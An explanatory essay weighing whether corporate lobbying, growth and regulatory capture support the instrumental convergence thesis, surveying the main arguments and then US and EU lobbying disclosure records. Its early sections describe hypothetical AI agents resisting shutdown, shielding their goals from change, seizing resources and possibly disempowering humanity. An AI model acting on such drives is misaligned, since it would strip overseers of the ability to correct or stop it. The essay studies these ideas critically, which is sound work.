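# Corporate lobbying, growth and regulatory capture as evidence of instrumental convergence

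## What instrumental convergence claims

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals leads capable agents to the same instrumental goals. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. If a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. She would have no use for the ticket if her sister moved in next door. Some instrumental goals, however, serve nearly everybody. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns, which people with very different final goals all file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of the things they want.

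The claim comes from artificial intelligence research, where philosophers and computer scientists use it to reason about machines whose final goals nobody knows in advance. Little of the reasoning is specific to machines, though. Some people point to organizations as a real-world test, since firms, agencies and charities with different missions often seem to grow, lobby and resist closure in similar ways.

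### The thesis and the goals it covers

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

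Omohundro's standard illustration is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies each drive to this robot in turn. If somebody unplugs the robot, it can't win any more games, so it has a reason to prevent the unplugging. If somebody rewrites its goal to include checkers, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to resist that too. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid any of these actions. *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a set of Omohundro's slides, extends the reasoning to anything approximately rational and lists animals, humans, corporations and countries.

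Most later writers quote Bostrom's wording of the thesis. He wrote that several things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, across many final goals and many kinds of situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five and qualified each, and the qualifications matter a good deal when the agents have rivals and budgets.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
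|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may have little need to save any one copy |
| Keeping one's final goals | A later self with other goals would stop working for the present ones | An agent may change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain |
| Better thinking | Better decisions reach the goal more often | Reliable expert advice may be cheaper |
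| Better technology | It yields more of what the agent wants from the same inputs | It may cost more to acquire and learn than it returns |
| Resources | Matter, energy and money serve almost any project | Rivals of similar strength may make further acquisition a poor investment |

An agent with a modest final goal may still have reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each round of checks is worth less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get more resources and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop. The argument depends mostly on the first condition, which real agents seldom meet.

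*Instrumental convergence*, an article from the AI alignment reference site Arbital, adds two cautions. First, convergence describes a default, so a single agent that behaves otherwise does not refute it. Second, an action can help with a goal and still be the wrong choice. A traveller could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, but this would be a mistake if someone else is selling one for $400. Showing that a strategy is convergent therefore requires showing that it beats the alternatives for most goals, not just that it beats doing nothing. Broad strategies such as "acquire resources" meet this requirement more easily than narrow ones such as "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". Lobbying is a fairly narrow strategy, since a firm could spend the same money on a factory.

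### Three strengths of the claim

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that writers on the subject often treat as one.

The weakest of them, which he calls Goal Realization, is that several things would increase the chance that an agent's final goal is realized, for a wide range of goals and situations. This is a claim about usefulness, and money is an obvious example of something useful in this way.

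Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. It is harder to establish because agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Money is also useful to Omohundro's chess robot, which does rob the bank because it has only one goal and nothing to weigh against it.

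Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer will take it at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Evidence that many agents want more money or influence therefore doesn't show how much they want or what they would do to get it. Thorstad objects that the argument for AI catastrophe needs this stronger claim, while the argument's defenders mostly offer support for the weaker ones.

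The same distinctions apply to organizations. Goal Realization covers the claim that a friendly regulator would be useful to most companies, while Goal Pursuit covers whether most companies actually try to get one. There are records that bear on the second question. No ordinary company's lobbying comes close to the catastrophic degree.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) sought a proof where earlier arguments had relied on intuition. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains software by reward. The model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as the environment allows.

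They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$ when the reward function is $R$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

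The central proof swaps rewards between states. In a simple case, an agent can go left or right, and the right-hand path leads to a region containing a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. If a reward function makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes it best to go right. Every reward function that makes left best has such a counterpart, so among all the ways of reshuffling a given set of rewards, at least as many make right best as make left best. This is the sense in which optimal policies "tend" to keep options open.

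Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run, shutdown is one of many states where it could stay, and most reshufflings put the best reward somewhere else. They apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. Dying leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive can lead to thousands of other endings, so most reward functions make it best not to die at once, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. In a small example with a shutdown state, their proof covered at least half of the reshufflings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three-quarters. The fraction reflects the example's four states in which an agent can stay forever, only one of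 which is shutdown.

Turner and colleagues state most of the result's limits themselves. It concerns optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. The 2022 paper relaxes these assumptions considerably. Turner and colleagues also construct a case in which gaining power is usually a detour, so the action leading to more power is the best one for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. They call the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense a conjecture.

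### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad mainly objects to counting reshuffled versions of an agent's values, because the agent acts only on the values it has. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reshufflings that favour a crime without making him more likely to commit one. The same may be true of an AI system that can learn values and whose training environment was reasonably well chosen.

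He extends the argument with a case he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. An agent that enters the network can never leave and does nothing there but count sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to neutralize dangerous agents, or a sensible agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being switched off, and the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. He also argues that the theorem bears mainly on whether an agent would resist being switched off, which it might do for a benign reason such as saving whales.

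The objection about counting seems right as far as it goes, and Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of it, noting that designers usually try to specify good reward functions and that some reshufflings may be more likely than others. The theorem does not address how far training narrows the goals an agent could end up with, which remains in dispute. The same applies to organizations, whose founders, owners and legislators choose their purposes from a small subset of the possible ones.

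### Some truth, limited prediction

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between these two. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) and whose final goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. He treats power as the range of prospects (sets of probabilities over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. If one option offers every prospect that another does, plus some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first option. If that option widens the range in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may accept some loss or risk to get it.

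But real options usually make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to take. His proof uses a choice like the following, with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four, leaving the other nine at one in twelve each. An agent that is content with every outcome except one does better with the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that cares about getting only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a one in four chance instead of one in nine. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

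Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little. It predicts better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any goal. It predicts worse when there are many competing agents, even the strongest has no such chance, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having. Companies, agencies and charities are in this second situation, so on Tarsney's analysis we should expect them to seek power less strongly and less consistently than a machine without rivals would. A mixed record among organizations would therefore count only modestly against the thesis as applied to such a machine.

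### Terms for organizations

Research on organizations describes influence and resources with terms such as lobbying and rent. Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence laws, rules or government decisions. Rent is income above what competition would allow, and laws or rules often create it. For example, when a city caps the number of taxi licences, the people who already hold one earn a rent. An investor-owned firm is controlled by the people who supply its capital, whereas a cooperative is controlled by its customers, suppliers or workers. The investor-owned firm is probably the closest organizational equivalent to Omohundro's chess robot, because its owners can state its goal in one word, profit. But the people who run it also have other goals, and most of them, like Thorstad, would not rob a bank to get money.

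## The argument from organizations, premise by premise

Researchers first looked to organizations for evidence partly because they had little from AI systems. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the conceptual argument for power-seeking to be strong and the empirical evidence weak. Some software agents had sought power in toy environments, but Hadshar found no convincing real-world case. A footnote in the review quotes the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, who in an interview called instrumental convergence "a very clear argument" and added that we can observe some of its effects in "human systems and corporations".

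Krakovna's remark is only a sentence long. A full version of the argument needs five premises:

1. **Diversity:** organizations differ in their final goals.
2. **Pursuit:** organizations with different final goals nevertheless pursue the same instrumental goals.
3. **Payoff:** those instrumental goals do help organizations to reach their final goals.
4. **Cause:** organizations pursue them because they help, and not because of shared staff, law, imitation or survival of the fittest.
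5. **Transfer:** what produces the pattern in organizations would also operate in artificial agents.

The payoff premise applies Thorstad's Goal Realization to organizations, and the pursuit premise does the same with his Goal Pursuit. None of the five premises corresponds to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so someone could accept them all and still reject the argument for AI catastrophe.

### Different goals, same behaviour

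To test whether convergence holds across final goals, we need agents whose final goals differ. If a thousand oil companies all lobby, we learn what profit-seeking agents tend to do, but very little about agents with other goals.

The founding documents of a charitable hospital, a dairy cooperative and a defence ministry name quite different purposes, so the diversity premise is true on paper, but a written purpose may have little influence on an organization's decisions. Cases where the mission conflicts with income are better evidence. If a charitable hospital keeps a loss-making ward open while a for-profit hospital closes its own, the two probably have different final goals. If both close the ward and charge as much as they can, the charity may be seeking profit too, despite its stated mission. The two hospitals then count as one example of a profit-seeker, and their similar behaviour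 is no evidence of convergence.

It is also unclear how far organizations have final goals in the sense the thesis needs. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes toward a goal without consistently choosing the best way to achieve it. She imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They make plans and forecast the market, but they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because their designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour. The real Walmart seems to fit this description fairly well. An organization like this can have a recognizable final goal and still pass up many things that would serve it, so the payoff premise could be true of it even if the pursuit premise is false.

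The pursuit premise would gain support if records showed that cooperatives, agencies and charities lobby, expand and fight closure much as investor-owned firms do. It would be doubtful if these habits were common in such firms but rare in other organizations.

It is hard to know what to infer from an organization that doesn't seek influence. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the objection that most people don't seem especially hungry for power. He answers that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return doesn't justify the effort, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In his view, whether people seek power depends on their abilities and circumstances as well as on what they want. A small charity may likewise have no lobbyist because the likely return doesn't justify the effort. Its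 response to an easy opportunity, such as a minister's offer of a seat on an advisory committee, would be more informative.

### Whether it helps, and whether that is why

Testing the payoff premise means comparing organizations that lobby or grow with similar ones that don't, and measuring the results by each organization's own final goal. That goal is profit for an investor-owned firm and something like curing patients for a hospital charity. Using the charity's budget as the measure would assume what the comparison is supposed to test. The premise fails if growth raises managers' salaries but does nothing for owners or patients. Many organizations might still converge on growth because it serves their managers' goals rather than their own.

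The cause premise is probably the hardest of the five to check. A cooperative might lobby because its board worked out that a proposed rule would cost the members money, or because its new head of public affairs came from a company where lobbying was routine. The spending records would look the same either way. Timing can help separate the two explanations. Lobbying that rises when a threatening bill appears and falls when it fails suggests calculation, while lobbying that continues for years after the threat has passed suggests habit or a department defending its budget. Minutes and internal emails would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

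Carlsmith discusses a version of this problem in humans. Some critics say that people seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who sought it, and that AI systems will have no such history. He replies that this often doesn't address the instrumental argument, which gives an agent a reason to seek power whatever its history, and that some proposed training methods resemble evolution anyway. He has more sympathy for a stronger version of the objection, which is that nobody was trying to make evolution produce creatures that don't seek power, while AI developers can try to build such systems and may not find it very hard.

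His first reply does not help much with organizations, because the argument from organizations uses observed behaviour as evidence of instrumental reasoning. If the behaviour had another cause, it is not evidence of such reasoning, even if the organization had a good instrumental reason to act that way.

### From organizations to machines

Carlsmith stresses that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, not a conceptual one, so the transfer premise needs its own support. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goal, plans carefully to send electricity only to town A, though its designers also wanted it to supply town B. This system could do a lot of harm to town B without ever considering a plan to gain power, such as hacking into more computers. He thinks training might produce systems that avoid such plans, but he suspects this would be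 delicate, since the system would have to keep overlooking something it was well placed to notice.

He also describes an experiment that is closer to the AI systems the argument is about than any organization is. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences.

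Here, agents with opposite goals converged, and the experimenters knew exactly what those goals were. Nobody knows the goals of a hospital or a ministry that exactly. Carlsmith is careful about how much to infer from the result because the environment was very simple and it isn't clear how much planning the agents did. The experimenters also seem to have set up the game to find out whether the agents would start using tools, and they were certainly not trying to discourage it.

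### Grace's argument about corporations

Krakovna mentions corporations in support of instrumental convergence, while Grace uses them to argue that the wider case for AI catastrophe "proves too much". She summarizes that case in three steps: advanced AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad for people, and they will be capable enough to take control of the future. Then she rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems.

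Much of the argument still works when applied to corporations. Goal-directed behaviour is valuable in a corporation, so we should expect corporations to be goal-directed. A corporation whose sole aim was to maximize revenue might do well for a while and then gather enough influence to pursue that aim at society's expense. Nobody knows how to give a corporation precisely the right goal instead. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability, so power should gradually pass to them. Grace admits that a couple of parts don't carry over, such as the one about machine learning, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them. The conclusion is that corporations will very likely ruin the future, which almost nobody believes. Corporations do cause serious problems, but people and other organizations have more or less kept them under control. Grace infers that the original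 argument must be leaving something out.

She anticipates three objections to the comparison: corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent; corporations may not be smart enough to take over; and they may not be coherent enough. She answers that if any of these explains why corporations are survivable, anyone making the argument about AI should say so and show that AI systems will be different.

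Grace says that corporations do seek power, so she and Krakovna may disagree less than they appear to. Krakovna's remark concerns Goal Pursuit, while Grace's doubts are about whether power-seeking reaches a catastrophic degree. Grace explains the gap between the two mostly by the effort involved. She writes that taking over the universe would help her pursue romance if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that it isn't worth considering. She also imagines AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In that case, people end up buying an enormous amount from Amazon, perhaps too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales.

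Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each one contains a fairly small number of people, so it would be surprising if one threatened all the rest. A corporation might still be dangerous if its people worked together extremely well, but their values only partly agree and they are hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein think AI systems don't have the same limit, and that developers will keep building more capable ones until some could overpower us. They do think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long term, but that this would happen much more slowly than AI is advancing, if at all.

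Limited ability seems a good explanation of why corporations have not destroyed us, and it leaves open what a corporation would do if it were strong enough. It also has an advantage over the reply that corporations consist of humans. Employees may restrain a company, but they also bring their own ambitions to work, and those ambitions could explain much of its lobbying and growth. Anyone who sets Grace's argument aside because corporations are full of people should therefore also give corporate lobbying less weight as evidence about machines. The explanation from ability does not weaken that evidence, because an organization can want influence for the same reason a machine would and be too weak to get much of it.

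### Governments as the better comparison

The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation. If we want to know what very capable agents do, we should probably look at the most capable ones available.

Governments have a worse record than companies. Powerful governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power over their own populations and caused disasters. Companies have done nothing quite like this, but governments would not let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, and they may well limit any company that threatens to become a rival. The restraint that Grace observes in corporations could therefore come largely from the limits governments place on them.

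Governments also come closer than companies to the case where Tarsney expects the thesis to be most predictive, because a government has some chance of nearly absolute power, at least within its own borders. But no government has ruled everybody or lasted forever. Governments also differ from companies in that they are supposed to protect their citizens, and many must answer to voters. Including governments makes Grace's argument considerably less reassuring, but the historical record still does not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

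### How much a given observation should count

Both sides can explain away nearly any evidence. A defender of the thesis can say that a charity that doesn't lobby found lobbying too expensive, and a sceptic can say that a charity that does lobby copied its neighbours. Neither explanation is unreasonable, and Carlsmith's billion-dollar cheque shows that cost matters. But if a claim fits every possible record, no record supports it. We need observations that would be likely if the thesis were true and unlikely if it were false.

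Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Let $T$ be the claim that organizations with a wide range of final goals seek political influence because it helps them, and let $E$ be something we observe. Then

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(\text{not }T\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid \text{not }T)}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. If it is close to 1, the observation should hardly change anyone's mind. The probabilities in the following table are invented for illustration, and each row starts from a prior probability of 1/2 for $T$.

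| Observation | Probability if $T$ is true | Probability if $T$ is false | Confidence in $T$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned firms lobby | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Investor-owned firms do not lobby | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Organizations with other missions lobby | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Organizations with other missions do not lobby | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22% |

Lobbying by investor-owned firms barely changes the estimate, because these firms share one final goal. If influence were useful only for making profits, they would lobby about as much as if it were useful for everything. Lobbying by organizations with other missions is much stronger evidence, because it is more than twice as likely if $T$ is true as if it is false. Treating the two observations as independent gives an estimate of 75%, only slightly higher than the second observation alone would give.

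Twenty investor-owned firms that lobby provide little more evidence for $T$ than the first few do, because the firms aren't independent. If the first few lobby for profit, the others almost certainly will too, whether or not $T$ is true. Multiplying together the ratios for all twenty firms (0.9/0.8, or 1.125, for each) gives odds of more than ten to one in favour of $T$, but that calculation wrongly treats the firms as independent.

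The figure most open to dispute is 0.3, the chance that organizations with other missions would lobby even if $T$ were false. Every rival cause of lobbying raises it. Suppose that charities hire their managers from industry and copy what industry does, so that the chance is 0.7. Then their lobbying raises confidence in $T$ from 50% only to 53%, which makes it no better than evidence from investor-owned firms. The diversity premise affects the same number, because a charity that secretly runs for profit would lobby for the same reason as a firm. So the strength of the best evidence from organizations depends mostly on the diversity and cause premises.

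### Which comparisons are worth making

Counts of how many large companies lobby are therefore a poor test of the thesis, although records of corporate lobbying can still show how profitable it is and how far firms will go. A better test compares organizations that do the same work for different owners. A mutual insurer, which its policyholders control, faces the same regulators and bills as an investor-owned insurer and pays about the same for a lobbyist. If the two lobby equally hard, the difference in final goals apparently matters little. If the investor-owned insurer lobbies far more, lobbying probably has more to do with profit than with goals in general. But the two insurers also recruit from the same pool of people and obey the same laws, which could explain a similarity between them, so finding one would not settle the cause premise.

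Following a single organization over time helps with that problem, because its mission, staff and the laws it works under usually change slowly, while the stakes in a particular bill can change within weeks. Comparing organizations that have little contact also helps, because they have had less chance to copy each other or exchange staff.

Cases where an instrumental goal stops serving the final one are rarer, but they may tell us the most. Imagine a charity that exists to eliminate one disease and succeeds. Its survival no longer serves its purpose, so if it valued survival purely as a means, it would close. If it looks for a second disease instead, the more likely explanation is that its staff want to keep their jobs, or that survival has become a final goal. Someone who treats resistance to closure as evidence for convergence would count the charity that carried on as support and the one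 that closed as counterevidence, which is close to the reverse of what instrumental reasoning implies.

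## How lobbying is measured and what the records miss

The United States has unusually detailed lobbying records, which Bloomberg Government (2026) used to put total spending on federal lobbying at about $5.3 billion in 2025. But the records have large gaps, which can bias a test of the pursuit premise that compares how hard different organizations lobby. If the records miss lobbying by charities and agencies, the premise looks weaker because these organizations seem less interested in influence than they are. Missing lobbying by investor-owned firms has the opposite effect, because it makes the difference between firms and other organizations seem smaller than it is.

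### Who has to register

Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 repealed the 1946 law and created a detailed system of reporting thresholds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. A 2007 amendment, the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, replaced six-monthly reports with quarterly ones. It also halved the money thresholds, according to the official notice *New Thresholds*, but because the reporting period was halved too, the thresholds stayed about the same per month.

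The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as a paid person who contacts covered officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president and senior members of the executive branch. Research and planning count towards the 20 percent if they support a contact.

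The money thresholds apply only if someone meets this definition of a lobbyist. Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has had to register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (Inside Political Law, 2025) describes these amounts as low and the test for being a lobbyist as relatively high, so the 20 percent rule probably keeps more people off the register than the money thresholds do. The House guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for a client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, however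 much the client pays.

Several exemptions apply mainly to organizations that don't seek profit. A church's own communications with officials don't count as lobbying contacts, associations of elected officials don't register, and a firm that lobbies for a client free of charge has no income to report. A small charity may spend less than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, which is too little to require registration. The records therefore miss some of the lobbying by and for these organizations, which makes the pursuit premise look weaker than it is.

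### What a quarterly report contains

A registered firm or organization must report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report gives codes for the general issues, a description of the specific ones (with bill numbers, if any), the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. It also gives one figure for income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000. If the amount is below $5,000, the filer only ticks a box.

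The report doesn't name the officials contacted or divide the money between issues. If a company reports $500,000 and lists a tax bill, a trade dispute and a patent rule, outsiders can't tell whether the tax bill took most of the money or almost none. This makes the cause premise harder to test, because a single total can hide a rise and fall in lobbying on one bill. It doesn't bias the evidence on the pursuit premise in either direction.

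Organizations also needn't state in their reports which side they took. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to infer these positions from reports filed between 2009 and 2022. They used the language model GPT-4 to identify positions in lines that mentioned a bill and contained words such as "endorse" or "defeat". Where the text was unclear, a second program inferred the position from links between groups, lobbyists, bills and legislators. GPT-4 agreed with human readers on 97 percent of 391 clear cases, and the second program was right about 79 percent of the time in tests. The resulting dataset contains about 279,000 positions taken by some 12,000 groups.

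Of the 82,421 positions that GPT-4 extracted directly from the text, just over half were monitoring a bill, and only 7 percent were outright opposition. Monitoring a bill takes little effort and doesn't necessarily mean trying to change it. Counting every bill an organization lists therefore exaggerates how much influence it seeks, which makes the pursuit premise look stronger.

Filed reports seem fairly accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, checks a sample every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it examined 101 reports and estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports. However, about 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. The law doesn't require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't, so the audit provides little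 evidence of how much lobbying is missing from the records. The prosecutors responsible for enforcement reported no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025.

### From a filing to a dataset

One of the reports in GAO's sample came from the lobbying firm BGR Government Affairs. It lists the client as "WK KELLOGG CO (FKA KELLOGG COMPANY)", where FKA means "formerly known as". BGR files such reports electronically, and the Senate puts them in a public database. OpenSecrets and LobbyView turn these filings into data that researchers can use. OpenSecrets is a nonprofit that tracks lobbying and campaign money. LobbyView, which the political scientist In Song Kim launched at MIT, started with 1.2 million lobbying records, according to *Database shines a bright light on Washington lobbying* (2018).

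Before a researcher can use the BGR report in a study of companies, someone has to identify the client company, and the label here is misleading. In 2023 the old Kellogg Company spun off its North American cereal business as WK Kellogg Co and renamed itself Kellanova. A program that relied on the label could attribute many years of the former parent's lobbying to the new cereal company.

LobbyView deals with the problem by attaching a company code from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, used these codes to measure lobbying by large American companies. Their *Online Appendix to "The Political Power of Firms"* describes dropping every record without a code and adding up the rest by company and year. For campaign donations, where donors type in their employer's name, Bombardini and Trebbi had software suggest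 similar names and checked the suggestions by hand. Compustat keeps only a company's latest name, so this method can miss donations made before a merger. It can also miss subsidiaries with different names, such as Meta's Instagram. OpenSecrets' standardized names solve some of these cases, but many records lack one.

Dropping records without a company code makes sense in a study of large companies, but it removes the organizations that would best test convergence. GAO's sample of 101 reports includes ones for cities, a school district, the National Audubon Society and the diabetes charity Breakthrough T1D. A dataset limited to listed companies would leave all of these out and could make it look as if only businesses lobby.

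### Meetings in Brussels

The European Commission publishes a different kind of record, which shows who met whom and on what date. It covers meetings held by commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of the Commission's departments. *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* (Wiedemann, 2022) uses the records from December 2014 to November 2019, which include over 3,600 meetings with firms, as well as meetings with trade associations, labour unions and non-governmental organizations.

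Wiedemann preferred to measure lobbying by meetings rather than spending, partly because the EU's register of lobbyists was voluntary, which made its spending figures less detailed and reliable than American ones. He also argues that money matters less in EU politics, where lobbyists mostly offer information. Meetings are also better for testing the pursuit premise, because an hour with a commissioner is the same unit for a charity as for a carmaker, while a dollar of lobbying may not be.

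Meeting records miss other kinds of contact. In 2014, when the Commission was considering stricter tests of car emissions, Volkswagen told it by email that high-speed tests "must be deleted". The Commission's final proposal left them out, and the public learned of the email only through freedom-of-information requests. The records also leave out meetings with junior officials and national governments. Wiedemann found that companies from countries with business-friendly governments lobbied more at home than in Brussels. These companies therefore lobby more than EU records show, which makes the pursuit premise look stronger.

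### Lobbying outside the register

"Shadow lobbying" is work that influences policy without meeting the legal definition of lobbying. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of Tom Daschle, a former Democratic Senate leader who joined the law and lobbying firm Alston & Bird in 2005 as a "special policy adviser". He advised corporate clients on policy but did not register as a lobbyist until 2016, on the grounds that direct lobbying took up less than 20 percent of his time. Others advise on strategy and leave the phone calls to colleagues. Bombardini and Trebbi suggest that companies may use such methods more than nonprofits do, because their customers or workers might object to open political activity. If so, the register understates corporate lobbying more than nonprofit lobbying and makes firms and nonprofits look more alike than they are.

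Adding up all the lobbying reports would count some money twice. A registered company must include in its total the share of its trade association dues that the association spends on lobbying, and the association, if registered, reports the same money again. The fees that a registered company pays to a lobbying firm also appear twice, as the company's expense and as the firm's income.

However, a member with no lobbyist of its own files nothing. The association has to disclose that member only if the member contributed more than $5,000 in the quarter and helped plan or supervise the lobbying. Some organizations that appear not to lobby are therefore paying others to do it. The records understate support for the pursuit premise if these hidden members are hospitals or cooperatives, and overstate it if they are investor-owned companies.

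The federal definition also excludes lobbying of state governments and campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. States are the main regulators of insurance, so federal filings would miss much of the lobbying by a mutual insurer and its investor-owned rival. Organizations may instead report their spending under the tax-law definition, which includes state lobbying and public campaigns, but they cannot then subtract those items. If the mutual insurer used the tax definition and its rival used the disclosure law's definition, the mutual could report far more for identical work. Charities have a similar choice, and if they choose the tax definition more often than companies do, their totals will be too high by comparison.

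### Is spending a good measure of activity?

Even complete spending figures would mix the amount of lobbying with its price. Bombardini and Trebbi argue that part of a lobbyist's fee pays for reputation and political ties. A company that hires a well-connected former official may spend several times as much as a charity whose own employee makes the same number of visits. Spending would then exaggerate the difference and make the pursuit premise look weaker. But the company may also get better access for its money, so counting visits could understate the difference.

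Bombardini and Trebbi conclude that reported spending overstates a firm's influence because of these fees and understates it because of shadow lobbying. They can't estimate which error is larger, so they use the reported figures without adjustment.

### The political footprint

Lobbying is only one way to gain influence. Bombardini and Trebbi reproduce an "Influence Wheel" that the tobacco company Philip Morris drew up for internal use and that became public through the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s. It shows lobbying alongside campaign contributions, grassroots mobilization and public advocacy. A company that cuts back on one of these may be switching to another, so Bombardini and Trebbi add several together to calculate a "political footprint" for each of 716 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500.

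| Component | How they value it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contributions | Dollars given by the company, its political action committee and its employees | Some employees give for personal reasons |
| Lobbying | Spending reported under the disclosure law | Misses unregistered work |
| Political charity | 14.3 percent of what the company's foundation pays out | Applies one average share to every company |
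| Employees' votes | Estimated number of US employees times $145.60 | Assigns a value even if the company never tries to sway them |
| Political connections | Recent moves from federal agencies into top company jobs, valued by their estimated effect on government contracts | Leaves out other benefits and other kinds of tie |

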